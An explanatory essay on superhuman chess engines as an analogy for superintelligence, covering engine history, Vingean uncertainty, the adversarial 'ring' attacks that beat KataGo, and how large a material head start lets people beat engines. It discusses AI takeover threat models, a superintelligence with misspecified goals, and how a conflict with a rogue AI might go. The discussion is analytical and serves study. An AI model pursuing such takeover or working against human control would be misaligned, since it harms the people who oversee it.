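# Chess and superhuman chess engines as an analogy for superintelligence

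## How did chess come to stand for machines surpassing people?

People who warn about superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks, often compare facing one to playing a modern chess engine. You can predict that the engine will beat you even though you cannot predict its moves.

A chess engine is a program that chooses its moves by evaluating positions and searching ahead. The best engines have been stronger than the best human players for about twenty years, and chess is a convenient example of machines surpassing people because the game is familiar and nobody disputes the result. But chess had this meaning long before any machine played it well. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) begins the story with the Automaton Chess Player, which the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770. It was a hoax with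 a person hidden inside, but it toured for 84 years, and its audiences took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. The first genuine chess-playing machine came in 1914, when the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built one that could play the ending of king and rook against king. When the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess in 1965, he called it the drosophila of artificial intelligence, the fruit fly on which the new field would do its basic experiments.

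### Turing's paper program

Alan Turing wrote rules for playing chess before any computer could run them, but the sources disagree about the year. Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists* gives 1947. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* gives 1948, with Turing's friend David Champernowne helping him. History of Information's *Turing Plays the First Programmed Chess Game on Paper* dates both the program and its games to 1952. Turing published his account in 1953.

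The rules gave points to features of a position. According to ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, a move earned one point if it kept castling possible later, another if castling could follow on the next move, and one more if the move was castling itself. A pawn earned 0.2 points for each rank it had advanced and 0.3 if a piece other than a pawn defended it. A threat of mate earned one point and a check half a point. Turing ran the program himself with pencil and paper, and needed more than half an hour for each move. The program beat Champernowne's wife, a beginner, and lost to Alick Glennie, a colleague.

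### How an engine works

Turing's list is an evaluation, a rule that turns a position into a number. The simplest version counts material, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, then adjusts for things like king safety.

A chess engine searches some way ahead, stops, and evaluates the positions it has reached, because it can't search every possible game to its end. In principle, such a search would reveal the best first move by working backwards from the final positions, since chess is finite and has perfect information, meaning that each player sees everything that bears on the play. But there are far too many games to search. Ensmenger takes a typical master game as 42 moves by each side, with about 38 legal moves to choose from at each turn. That makes 38 to the power of 84 lines of play, a number with 133 digits.

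It then works back from those numbers using a rule called minimax. Suppose White is choosing between two opening moves, and positive numbers favour White. After the first, Black's possible replies lead to positions worth +0.1 and +0.4. After the second, they lead to +0.6 and −0.2. White would like to reach +0.6, but Black would choose the reply that leads to −0.2. Since Black's best reply to the first move still leaves White with +0.1, White should play that move. A deep search repeats this step, taking the maximum on White's turns and the minimum on Black's.

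Alpha-beta pruning saves most of the work. Once the engine has established that the first move guarantees +0.1, and it finds a reply to the second move worth −0.2, it can reject the second move without examining Black's other replies. The search may still stop one move before a disaster, which is known as the horizon problem. Engines reduce this risk by following captures and other tactical lines further, until the position is quiet enough to evaluate.

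In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described two kinds of chess program. Type A would search all moves to a fixed depth, and he expected it to be slow and weak. He preferred Type B, which would search only the promising lines, as strong human players do. But Type A was easy to program, and faster computers made it stronger without further work from programmers, so by the early 1970s competing designs had almost disappeared.

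For decades, people designed the evaluation by hand. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the Stockfish of 2016, then the strongest free engine, as a sum of handcrafted features with carefully tuned weights. Their own program, DeepMind's AlphaZero, instead used a neural network that took in a position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search used those outputs to decide which lines to examine. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its estimates came closer to the actual result and its move probabilities came closer to the moves the search had favored. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. AlphaZero examined about 80,000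 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and Silver and colleagues remark that this selectiveness is close to what Shannon had wanted. Stockfish added a neural network to its own evaluation in 2020.

### Early warnings

The worry about control is nearly as old as chess programs, though the problem still looked harmless in February 1950. That month, Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* said that a chess machine might well defeat its programmer, but that an annoyed designer could easily weaken it again.

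W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, argued in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?", that a machine could surpass its maker. The common objection was that a machine can produce only what its maker put into it. Ashby replied that Darwin's natural selection produces designs without a designer, and that a machine that tries random variations and keeps the ones that win can likewise arrive at play its maker never knew. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* explains that a programmer who lists all the good moves gets a chess machine no better than the programmer, but one who builds a machine to compare alternatives and remember its successes can get something better. This argument is about ability and leaves open who would be in charge of such a machine.

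Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, argued that machines able to learn from experience would probably soon outstrip people. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits on one another. He expected them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. His forecast was about thinking machines in general, and chess programs were just the closest thing to one that anyone had tried to write down.

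The fullest of these texts is by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, built the case on programs that already existed. A program with fixed weights, like Turing's, strikes its opponent as rigid. A learning program stops from time to time, compares the games it has won with those it has lost, and changes the weights. IBM's checkers program worked like this, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training it could beat the man who had programmed it. Chess programs were still at a fair amateur level, and Wiener reported that friends in the field expected master play in 10 to 25 years. (They were about right. A program called Belle earned a master's rating in the United States in 1983.)

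Wiener drew two conclusions from this. The first answers the argument in *Scientific American* that the designer can always weaken the machine. People can intervene only if they know that something is going wrong, and a machine that works much faster than they do may have finished before they find out. The second is about goals. No military could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener therefore warned, in a line that people in AI safety still quote, that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

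Wiener warned of a machine that plays on your side and wins, but whose victory is worthless or worse, whereas in the modern analogy the machine is your opponent. Treating a superintelligence as an opponent assumes that its goals have already diverged from ours, and nothing about chess shows that they have.

Film portrayed the chess machine as an opponent. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL, beats an astronaut at chess. Griffith Review's *The defence* interprets this heavy defeat as foreshadowing HAL's mutiny.

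### From club player to champion

Real programs were far weaker than HAL. In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Ten years later, the best program was Mac Hack, written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, which entered human tournaments in Massachusetts and played at the level of an ordinary club member.

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, beating Northwestern University's Chess 4.7 by 3.5 to 1.5, though the program won one game. Programs first beat grandmasters in 1988. HiTech, from Carnegie Mellon University, won a short match against Arnold Denker, who was in his seventies. Later that year Deep Thought, from the same university, beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title,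 in a tournament game.

IBM hired Deep Thought's builders, and the result was Deep Blue. A comment on Arbital's *Deep Blue*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the score of its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996: Kasparov won 4–2. In May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch by 3.5 to 2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws. (Arbital files the entry under "Vingean uncertainty", its name for being unsure of a smarter agent's actions while being confident of their outcome.)

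Deep Blue beat Kasparov by a single point in 1997. Twenty years later, people could no longer compete with the best engines, and AlphaZero was tested against another engine, Stockfish 8. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules, and overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. The full run lasted nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then played Stockfish in a 100-game match at one minute a move, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. Stockfish's developers objected to the conditions, including the fixed time per move and the small amount of memory Stockfish had for storing positions. The objection was fair, but AlphaZero still won clearly in a longer match under better conditions, which DeepMind published in *Science* in 2018. It won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6.

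### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure such differences by Elo rating, a number for playing strength in which the gap between two players gives their expected scores. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. AlphaZero's 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish correspond to a lead of about 100 rating points, which is solid but not enormous.

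The blog post *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* rates Stockfish 17 at 3640. That is 790 points above a person rated 2850, about the level of Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of recent times. Dividing the gap by 400 gives 1.975, and 10 to that power is about 94, so the person's expected score is 1/(1 + 94), or roughly 1%. This is equivalent to about two draws and 98 losses in a hundred games.

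That figure is unreliable because a rating has meaning only among players who play each other, directly or through common opponents. Carlsen's rating comes from games against people and Stockfish's from games against engines, and people and engines have rarely played serious games on even terms since the 2000s. According to the post, its engine ratings may be too low on the human scale. Top engines also draw with each other very often, which compresses the upper end of the engine scale. The gap is still very large, and Carlsen's true expected score may well be below 1%. Real games give better evidence than the formula of how much of the gap a handicap can close.

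### Was chess a good milestone?

For most of this history, people cared about chess programs because they expected a champion program to show something about intelligence. Shannon wrote that a machine that played well would force us either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what we mean by thinking. In a passage quoted by Ensmenger, Simon held that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might well not feel like playing.

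Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing else, which refuted the idea that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess that well. Most people responded by narrowing their idea of thinking, which was Shannon's second option. In Ensmenger's account, the minimax approach used very little chess knowledge, nearly all of it in the evaluation, and gave researchers few ideas they could use elsewhere. A superhuman chess program is therefore poor evidence that machines will soon surpass people at other things.

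*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong, because one design mastered chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network trained on chess could not play Go.

The refutation weakens the warning less than one might expect, because a machine that can reliably pick better moves than a person can win without a humanlike mind. Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though nobody thinks it understood what it was doing or wanted anything.

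Chess is also used as evidence about how quickly AI will surpass people. *The Problem* (2024) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. One of its premises is that AI will not stay at the human level for long. MIRI writes that in board games, AIs "spent little or no time" at the level of top professionals before passing it. Its main example is Go, where within a year programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

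AlphaZero fits the idea of machines quickly surpassing people, because it became better at chess than every human player in history within four hours of training. But the four hours cover only the training of one program, which used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the games and came after almost seventy years of research. AlphaZero also practised far more than a person could. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games, while AlphaZero played 44 million in training.

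Progress in chess was gradual when measured across the field instead of within a single program. Programs reached club level around 1967 and beat the world champion in 1997, gaining very roughly 45 rating points a year over those three decades. They also took years to pass the top professionals. Deep Blue's match came nine years after programs first beat grandmasters, and people still won occasional games against leading engines for several years after it. If MIRI's claim is meant to cover board games in general, it is wrong about chess, the most studied one.

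Which of these timescales matters depends on what one is worried about. Some people hope for years of warning, when AI is about as good as the best experts and everyone can see what is coming. For them the field's timescale matters, and the history of chess is mildly encouraging. The length of the training run matters more to those who fear that a single new system will be far stronger than the last. MIRI also has arguments that don't depend on chess, such as the speed of computer hardware compared with neurons. Chess does support its broader claim that progress doesn't stop at the human level. Engines kept improving after they passed the best human player, gaining something like 500 rating points in the two decades after Deep Blue.

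General language models reversed the order that Hofstadter expected. Champion chess came first, from programs that could do nothing else, and the first programs with anything like general competence played the game badly. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning competitions, ran a knockout tournament among eight leading models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final, where Grok repeatedly gave pieces away. Models forfeited a game if they kept proposing illegal moves, and one entrant went out in the first round that way. Those games are now sixteen months old, too old to show how well the models of December 2026 would play. How well a model plays unaided also matters less than it once did, because a model that can use a computer can run Stockfish.

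## How can you know who will win without knowing the moves?

It seems odd to be sure who will win a chess game without being able to predict any of its moves, since the moves determine the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, took up this puzzle in a 2008 post, *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines Kasparov playing Mr. G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either man's next move, he could only look for the best move himself, so he would make the same guess for both in any given position. He therefore asks what his belief that Kasparov is the better player consists of.

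He answers that the belief is about how the game will end. Kasparov wins in a vast number of possible final positions, but a vast number of others would prove the forecast wrong. The better you think Kasparov is, the more probability you put on the positions where he has won.

You can also predict an outcome without knowing the steps outside chess. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way the car will go at each junction, but you are confident that you will reach the airport, and you would be just as confident wherever the trip began. You only need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city.

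Vingean uncertainty, the inability to predict a smarter agent's exact moves, is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this idea to agents, claiming that where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves.

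A commenter on that entry objects that you could work through the program's calculations on paper. You could in principle, but the Stockfish that AlphaZero played in 2017 examined 70 million positions a second. At one position a second, you would need more than two years to reproduce a single second of its search. If you did the work in time, you would be playing as well as Stockfish, as the principle implies.

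More recent versions of the argument replace the human champion with Stockfish. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses Stockfish 17. Yudkowsky and Soares extend the comparison to AIs that act in the world. They argue that as these AIs get smarter, their actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that they will reach the outcome they are steering toward. In TIME on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky had more bluntly compared humanity facing a hostile superhuman intelligence to "a 10-year-old trying to play chess against Stockfish 15". The child adds emphasis, but Stockfish 15 would beat a grandmaster almost as surely.

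### RandomBlue

Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to answer an objection. If you have a probability for every move, it seems you should be able to combine them into a probability for the result. The forecast of the result would then add nothing to the forecasts of the moves.

You are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you write down a probability for every legal move. Giving each of 20 legal moves 5% is enough to be well calibrated, meaning that the things you call 5% likely happen 5% of the time. Then RandomBlue replaces Deep Blue and picks its moves at random using your probabilities, so if you gave a knight retreat 30%, it plays the retreat 30% of the time. Your forecast for any given position is the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

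To see where the difference comes from, suppose you give a certain knight sacrifice a 1% chance in each of a hundred positions. You suspect that one of the sacrifices is brilliant and the rest are blunders, but you can't tell which is which. If you are right, Deep Blue sacrifices the knight once, in the position where it works. RandomBlue also sacrifices it about once, so your forecast was equally good for both. But RandomBlue does it in a position picked by chance, and will almost certainly just lose a knight.

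Over a whole game, this ruins RandomBlue's play. Suppose that on each turn your forecast gives a total of 5% to moves that are in fact serious blunders. The chance that RandomBlue gets through 40 moves without playing one is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%. Deep Blue might not play any. You gave those moves 5% because you couldn't tell they were blunders, not because you expected Deep Blue to blunder on one move in twenty.

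This is also why a surprise means opposite things from the two players. Write EU[y] for Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning after move y. Deep Blue plays a move x only if

$$EU[x] > EU[y] \quad \text{for every other legal move } y$$

Suppose you expect the engine to play x, but it plays z, which you thought very unlikely. Ignoring ties, you have learned that z has higher expected utility than x. The likelier explanation is that z is much stronger than you realised, rather than that x is worse than you thought, because z also came out ahead of all the other moves you preferred to it. You should therefore lower your estimate of your own chances. If RandomBlue plays z, you learn only that its random choice was a move you had good reason to think poor, so you can expect to win sooner.

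All of this depends on the fact that you can't work out the consequences yourself. If you could run Deep Blue's calculation in your head, you would assign 100% probability to the right move each time, RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue, and neither would surprise you. You lack what Arbital calls logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what you already know. Chess is an unusually clear example because it has perfect information, so only the consequences are hidden from you. A stronger player knows more of them, so an unexpected move from that player can teach you something about chess itself. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) therefore treats the unpredictability of intelligence as quite different from noise.

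### What you have to know

To predict that an agent will win, you need to know its goal and that it is competent in the domain. The domain must also be too complex for you to know the best play yourself. A superintelligence raises different problems for each of these conditions.

Richness is the easiest condition to accept. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and then no opponent can beat them, however intelligent it is. Arbital accepts that superhuman play is impossible in a domain that simple and closed. But nobody knows perfect play in chess, let alone in the world at large.

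Competence is harder to establish. Stockfish has an enormous record of games as evidence, but a superintelligence is competent by definition, so the argument is conditional. If an AI is far better than people at whatever decides the outcome, you can expect it to get its way. This doesn't show whether anyone will build such an AI. You also can't infer competence from the fact that an AI keeps surprising you. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI may be unpredictable because it looks for solutions where people find it hard to look, even if it is less capable than they are overall. RandomBlue is unpredictable too. Competence also depends on the task, so the friend who drives so well at home might get lost in the next city.

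The serious problem is that the developers of a superintelligence may not know its goal. By contrast, the rules of chess define winning, and your friend told you where you were going. Arbital suggests inferring the goal from past results, on the principle that if an agent's actions keep having the same consequence, that consequence is probably its goal. This is sometimes good evidence, but past results usually fit several goals. For example, a friend who has driven you to the airport five times may have wanted to help you, or may work there and have been going anyway.

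Arbital also suggests that you may know more about an agent's methods than about its ends. Someone who found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that it was built to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Energy is useful for almost any purpose, so you might expect a superintelligence to acquire it whatever its purpose was. Arbital calls this idea instrumental convergence. But it only helps you predict the means an agent will use, and the chess argument was supposed to help you predict the result.

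If you don't know what a highly capable agent is aiming for, you can predict only that it will achieve its goal, not that it will beat you. Whether that is bad for you depends on the goal. The rules of chess guarantee that your opponent's win is your loss, but the same reasoning predicts that a good driver taking you to the airport will get you there in time for your plane.

### Trying without feelings

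A chess engine tries to win in the sense that its search picks the move with the best estimated outcome. If you defend against one threat, it plays a different move, and you still lose. It can do this without wanting or enjoying the win.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, as a time machine rather than a mind. The time machine checks how many paperclips the future would contain after each possible output, then gives the output that leads to the most. This helps people avoid reading human motives into the AI, such as assuming they could persuade it to trade with them, because nobody would try to persuade a time machine. The metaphor exaggerates the AI's abilities, since a time machine could also unlock any code by trying every key and looking ahead to see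 which one worked.

Chess engines have become easier to describe in terms of winning alone. A person watching an engine in 1985 might have noticed that it moved its queen more often than winning required. Nobody could find such a habit in a 2015 engine without a computer's help. An ordinary player can explain that engine's moves only by saying that they probably lead to a win. Yudkowsky likewise wrote in *TIME* that the danger from AIs doesn't depend on whether they are conscious.

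If so little is needed to have a goal, however, the argument may also apply to things that aren't intelligent, such as gravity. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom.

RandomBlue provides a test of whether predicting an outcome requires knowing a goal. If you replace each bounce of a pinball with a random draw from your own forecast of that bounce, the ball still rolls down into the hole. As another commenter observed, the forecasts of the individual bounces already imply the result, so you don't need to consider what the ball is aiming for. If you replace Kasparov's moves in the same way, he starts losing. The two also respond differently to obstacles. If the hole is raised a few inches, the ball will miss it, whereas Kasparov would find another way to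 win.

Thermostats are a better objection because they pass the test. If you set one to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature for months, but you can't predict when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. If you instead switched the heating on and off at random, at the rate you expect, the temperature would drift. The commenter who raised this concluded that there was nothing remarkable about Kasparov either, because control systems of every kind produce a steady result by varying their actions. Yudkowsky might have accepted this, and the argument is better without the mystery. A thermostat differs from Kasparov in how much it can cope with. It can't keep a room at 20°C with a window open in January, for example. Its actions are also unpredictable only because you can't foresee the weather. You could do its job if you could see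 the thermometer, but seeing the chessboard wouldn't let you play as well as Kasparov.

### Fortresses

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient, relative to you, if its strategy always does at least as well by its own goals as the best strategy you can think of. So if a chess engine is efficient relative to you and plays Y when you preferred X, you conclude that you misjudged X or Y. The article compares this to the stock market. Prices are often wrong, but if your uncle says he knows which shares will rise by 10% next month, you assume he is mistaken.

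A modern engine is efficient relative to an ordinary player. Whether it is efficient relative to the best human players is less clear, and Yudkowsky overreached on this point. He wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) during the match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, and made fun of professionals who thought they had spotted mistakes by AlphaGo. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, in which it played some moves that really were bad. Yudkowsky added a note admitting that this partly invalidated the essay, and described AlphaGo as probably "superhuman with bugs". But he insisted that machine chess had left that stage years before, and that even the smartest human could not see a flaw in an engine's play unaided. Arbital's entry is more cautious, and allows that a person might sometimes find a better move than a chess program.

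Fortresses show that the cautious version is correct. A fortress is a position that the weaker side can hold forever because the stronger side's extra pieces have no way in. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) describes one from an April 2025 game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open engine modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish, playing White, was attacking the king and rated its position as almost certainly winning. Leela gave up its queen and shut out White's queen and rooks. People can easily see why White can't make progress, but Stockfish manoeuvred for more than thirty moves and then sacrificed material in an attempt to break through. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

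*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* explains the weakness with a constructed position in which White has extra pieces but no way to make progress with them. Stockfish's evaluation heavily favours White. Because of the horizon problem, its search corrects the mistake only when it reaches the point where the fifty-move rule applies, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A commenter adds that developers know ways to detect fortresses but have left them out. Every change to Stockfish must pass a test of thousands of games, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them hasn't been worth the added complexity. The post also reports that Leela does no better on such positions, but the game above shows that this isn't true of all of them.

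So Stockfish isn't efficient relative to people in every position. As the post's title suggests, this hardly matters to anyone playing against it. To exploit the blind spot, you must first reach a fortress against an opponent that outplays you everywhere else, and then you only get a draw. Leela managed this, but it is far stronger than any human player, and Stockfish still won the match. A commenter on Arbital's entry had earlier argued that an AI can be dangerous before it is smarter than people in every way, so the warning doesn't require an assumption as strong as efficiency. The person who replied conceded that people often assume more efficiency than they need to.

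### The blind spot in Go

Superhuman programs failed much worse in Go, where people learned to beat them. Go players take turns placing stones, and they remove a group of their opponent's stones by completely surrounding it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest program available to the public. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly. The adversary couldn't see inside KataGo's network, but it could query the network for its move in any position and use the results to plan ahead.

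The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained again, and the next adversary exploited a deeper weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97% of a thousand games. It still won 72% of fifty games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes more than an hour a move on good home hardware.

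The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It wins only by steering KataGo into the one kind of position that KataGo misjudges. People could copy this strategy, and *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) names the player who did, Kellin Pelrine, an amateur and one of Wang's co-authors. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

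In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network evaluates whether a group is safe by combining local clues, a method that fails on big rings. Rings that would expose the failure appear in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so training did little to push the network toward a better method.

Fixing this has proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and then trained new adversaries against each:

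| Defence | What the new adversary achieved |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training | 56% wins against the May 2024 version |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, each side training against the other | 42% wins against the final version |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network | 78% wins |

In all three cases, the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move. Nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, which a human beginner can learn to avoid. The defences did make attacks require more compute, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. *ResTNet* (2024) combined the two types of network and sharply reduced the success rate of the existing ring attack from about 70%, but an attacker who can train again is a harder test.

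KataGo is an exception to the rule about surprising moves. If you watched it leave a huge group to die and reasoned as you would about Deep Blue, you would wrongly assume that it had found something profound. KataGo earned its excellent record against opponents who played normal Go, so the record was little evidence of how it would do against one built to exploit it. KataGo's developer, David Wu, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. The same could be true of any AI whose competence you know only from its record.

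How much hope the ring trick offers against a superintelligence depends on whether people can practise against it first. People had used KataGo for about three years without finding the trick. A program found it by playing as many games as it needed against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its losses. An AI's developers are in the same position before they release it, and could look for weaknesses while they still control it. Someone already in conflict with a superintelligence probably couldn't practise this way, and might have to find a weakness on the first attempt, against an opponent that can notice and adapt.

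## How large a head start do people need against an engine?

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. Miles thought it pointless to work out how the fight would go, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". In chess this holds if both sides start with the same pieces. But players of very different strength often play at odds, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. A game at odds is the better comparison if people start a conflict with an AI while they still hold nearly all the weapons, money and power stations, as they might.

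### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried to find out how large a head start a person needs to beat an engine. titotal is an ordinary online player with an estimated rating of 1100. The Elo formula gives a player with that rating about one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish 14 on even terms. To make the games winnable, titotal removed some of Stockfish's pieces and played it on Lichess at the site's highest level, where the engine thinks for one second per move.

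| Stockfish starts without | Nominal value | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 points | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 6 points | 2 wins in 4 games |
| Rook | 5 points | 1 win in about 50 games |
| Knight | 3 points | Lost all of a few games |

At queen odds, titotal just avoided big mistakes and exchanged pieces whenever possible. The game starts with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. Exchanging all the bishops and knights makes it 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and leaves Stockfish with few pieces to set traps with. The same strategy didn't work at rook odds. A rook usually sits in the corner until late in the game, so titotal was effectively playing Stockfish on level terms for a long time, and had lost most of the lead by the time the extra rook came into play.

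titotal concluded that Miles's argument proves too much. It would make it just as obvious that Stockfish can beat an amateur without its queen, and Stockfish couldn't. However intelligent one side is, some disadvantage in resources will be too great for it. titotal added that a less intelligent AI under human control might therefore defeat a much more intelligent one that had gone rogue.

### Engines built for odds

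Four games at two-bishop odds is a very small sample, but the choice of Stockfish as the opponent was a bigger problem. Stockfish chooses its moves as if you will always find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against best play, so it picks the one that loses least badly, even if another move would be more likely to confuse you. Readers pointed this out under the LessWrong copy of the post, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. One had noticed that in lost endgames Stockfish often moves its king away to delay checkmate as long as possible, which makes the win easier because the king no longer helps the defence. Another reader, lc, compared Stockfish to an AI that never sends its dangerous design to a biology lab because it assumes the staff are as clever as it is and would see what the design was for.

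Strong human players don't have this problem. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, once deliberately gave away his queen in every game of an online series and still reached a rating of 2500 on Chess.com. lc wondered whether someone could use the huge collections of online games to build an engine with superhuman skill at tricking people.

The developers of Leela's odds versions did something close to this. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine calculate with weaker replies from its opponent, and later trained networks specifically for odds games. According to a commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, the training opponent was Maia, a network that imitates human moves.

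Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the resulting style with rock-paper-scissors. If you choose at random, nobody can exploit you, but you gain nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. You would do better to play paper every time, at the risk that your opponent notices and switches to scissors. Leela's odds versions take that kind of risk. They will retreat a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange, which stops people from using the simple method that worked for titotal. They also steer for pawn structures that few people have played. People often fail to punish these moves, though another engine probably would.

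At first, letting Leela think for longer made it worse at this. Its search examines positions one at a time and gives more of its attention to whichever moves have done best so far, for both sides. Suppose it is considering a trap. Of its first ten looks at the opponent's replies, six go to the natural one, which gives Leela a 90% chance of winning, and four to the correct defence, which leaves it 10%. The trap then seems to be worth

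$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

As the search continues, it concentrates almost entirely on the correct defence, and the trap's value falls towards 0.1. Leela then plays a sounder move, even though a person might well have fallen for the trap.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solved this by freezing the opponent's replies. After a set number of looks, the search keeps drawing those replies in the same proportions (six to four in the example) while it goes on improving Leela's own moves. Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

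| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Leela's odds versions have used the method since February 2025, and Joshi reports that they gained about 150 rating points against people online. They now exploit people's weaknesses roughly as the adversary exploited KataGo's, though Leela, unlike the adversary, also plays its game well.

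### Results against strong players

David Navara, a leading Czech grandmaster, beat an early version at knight odds in March 2024, with six wins, two losses and two draws. In January 2025 the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin played Leela in eight slow games at the same odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Benjamin had an hour a game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela answered almost instantly. Benjamin won the first two games, Leela won one later game, and the other five were drawn. Benjamin won the match 4.5–3.5, after what *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* calls a "miracle draw" for Leela in the last game.

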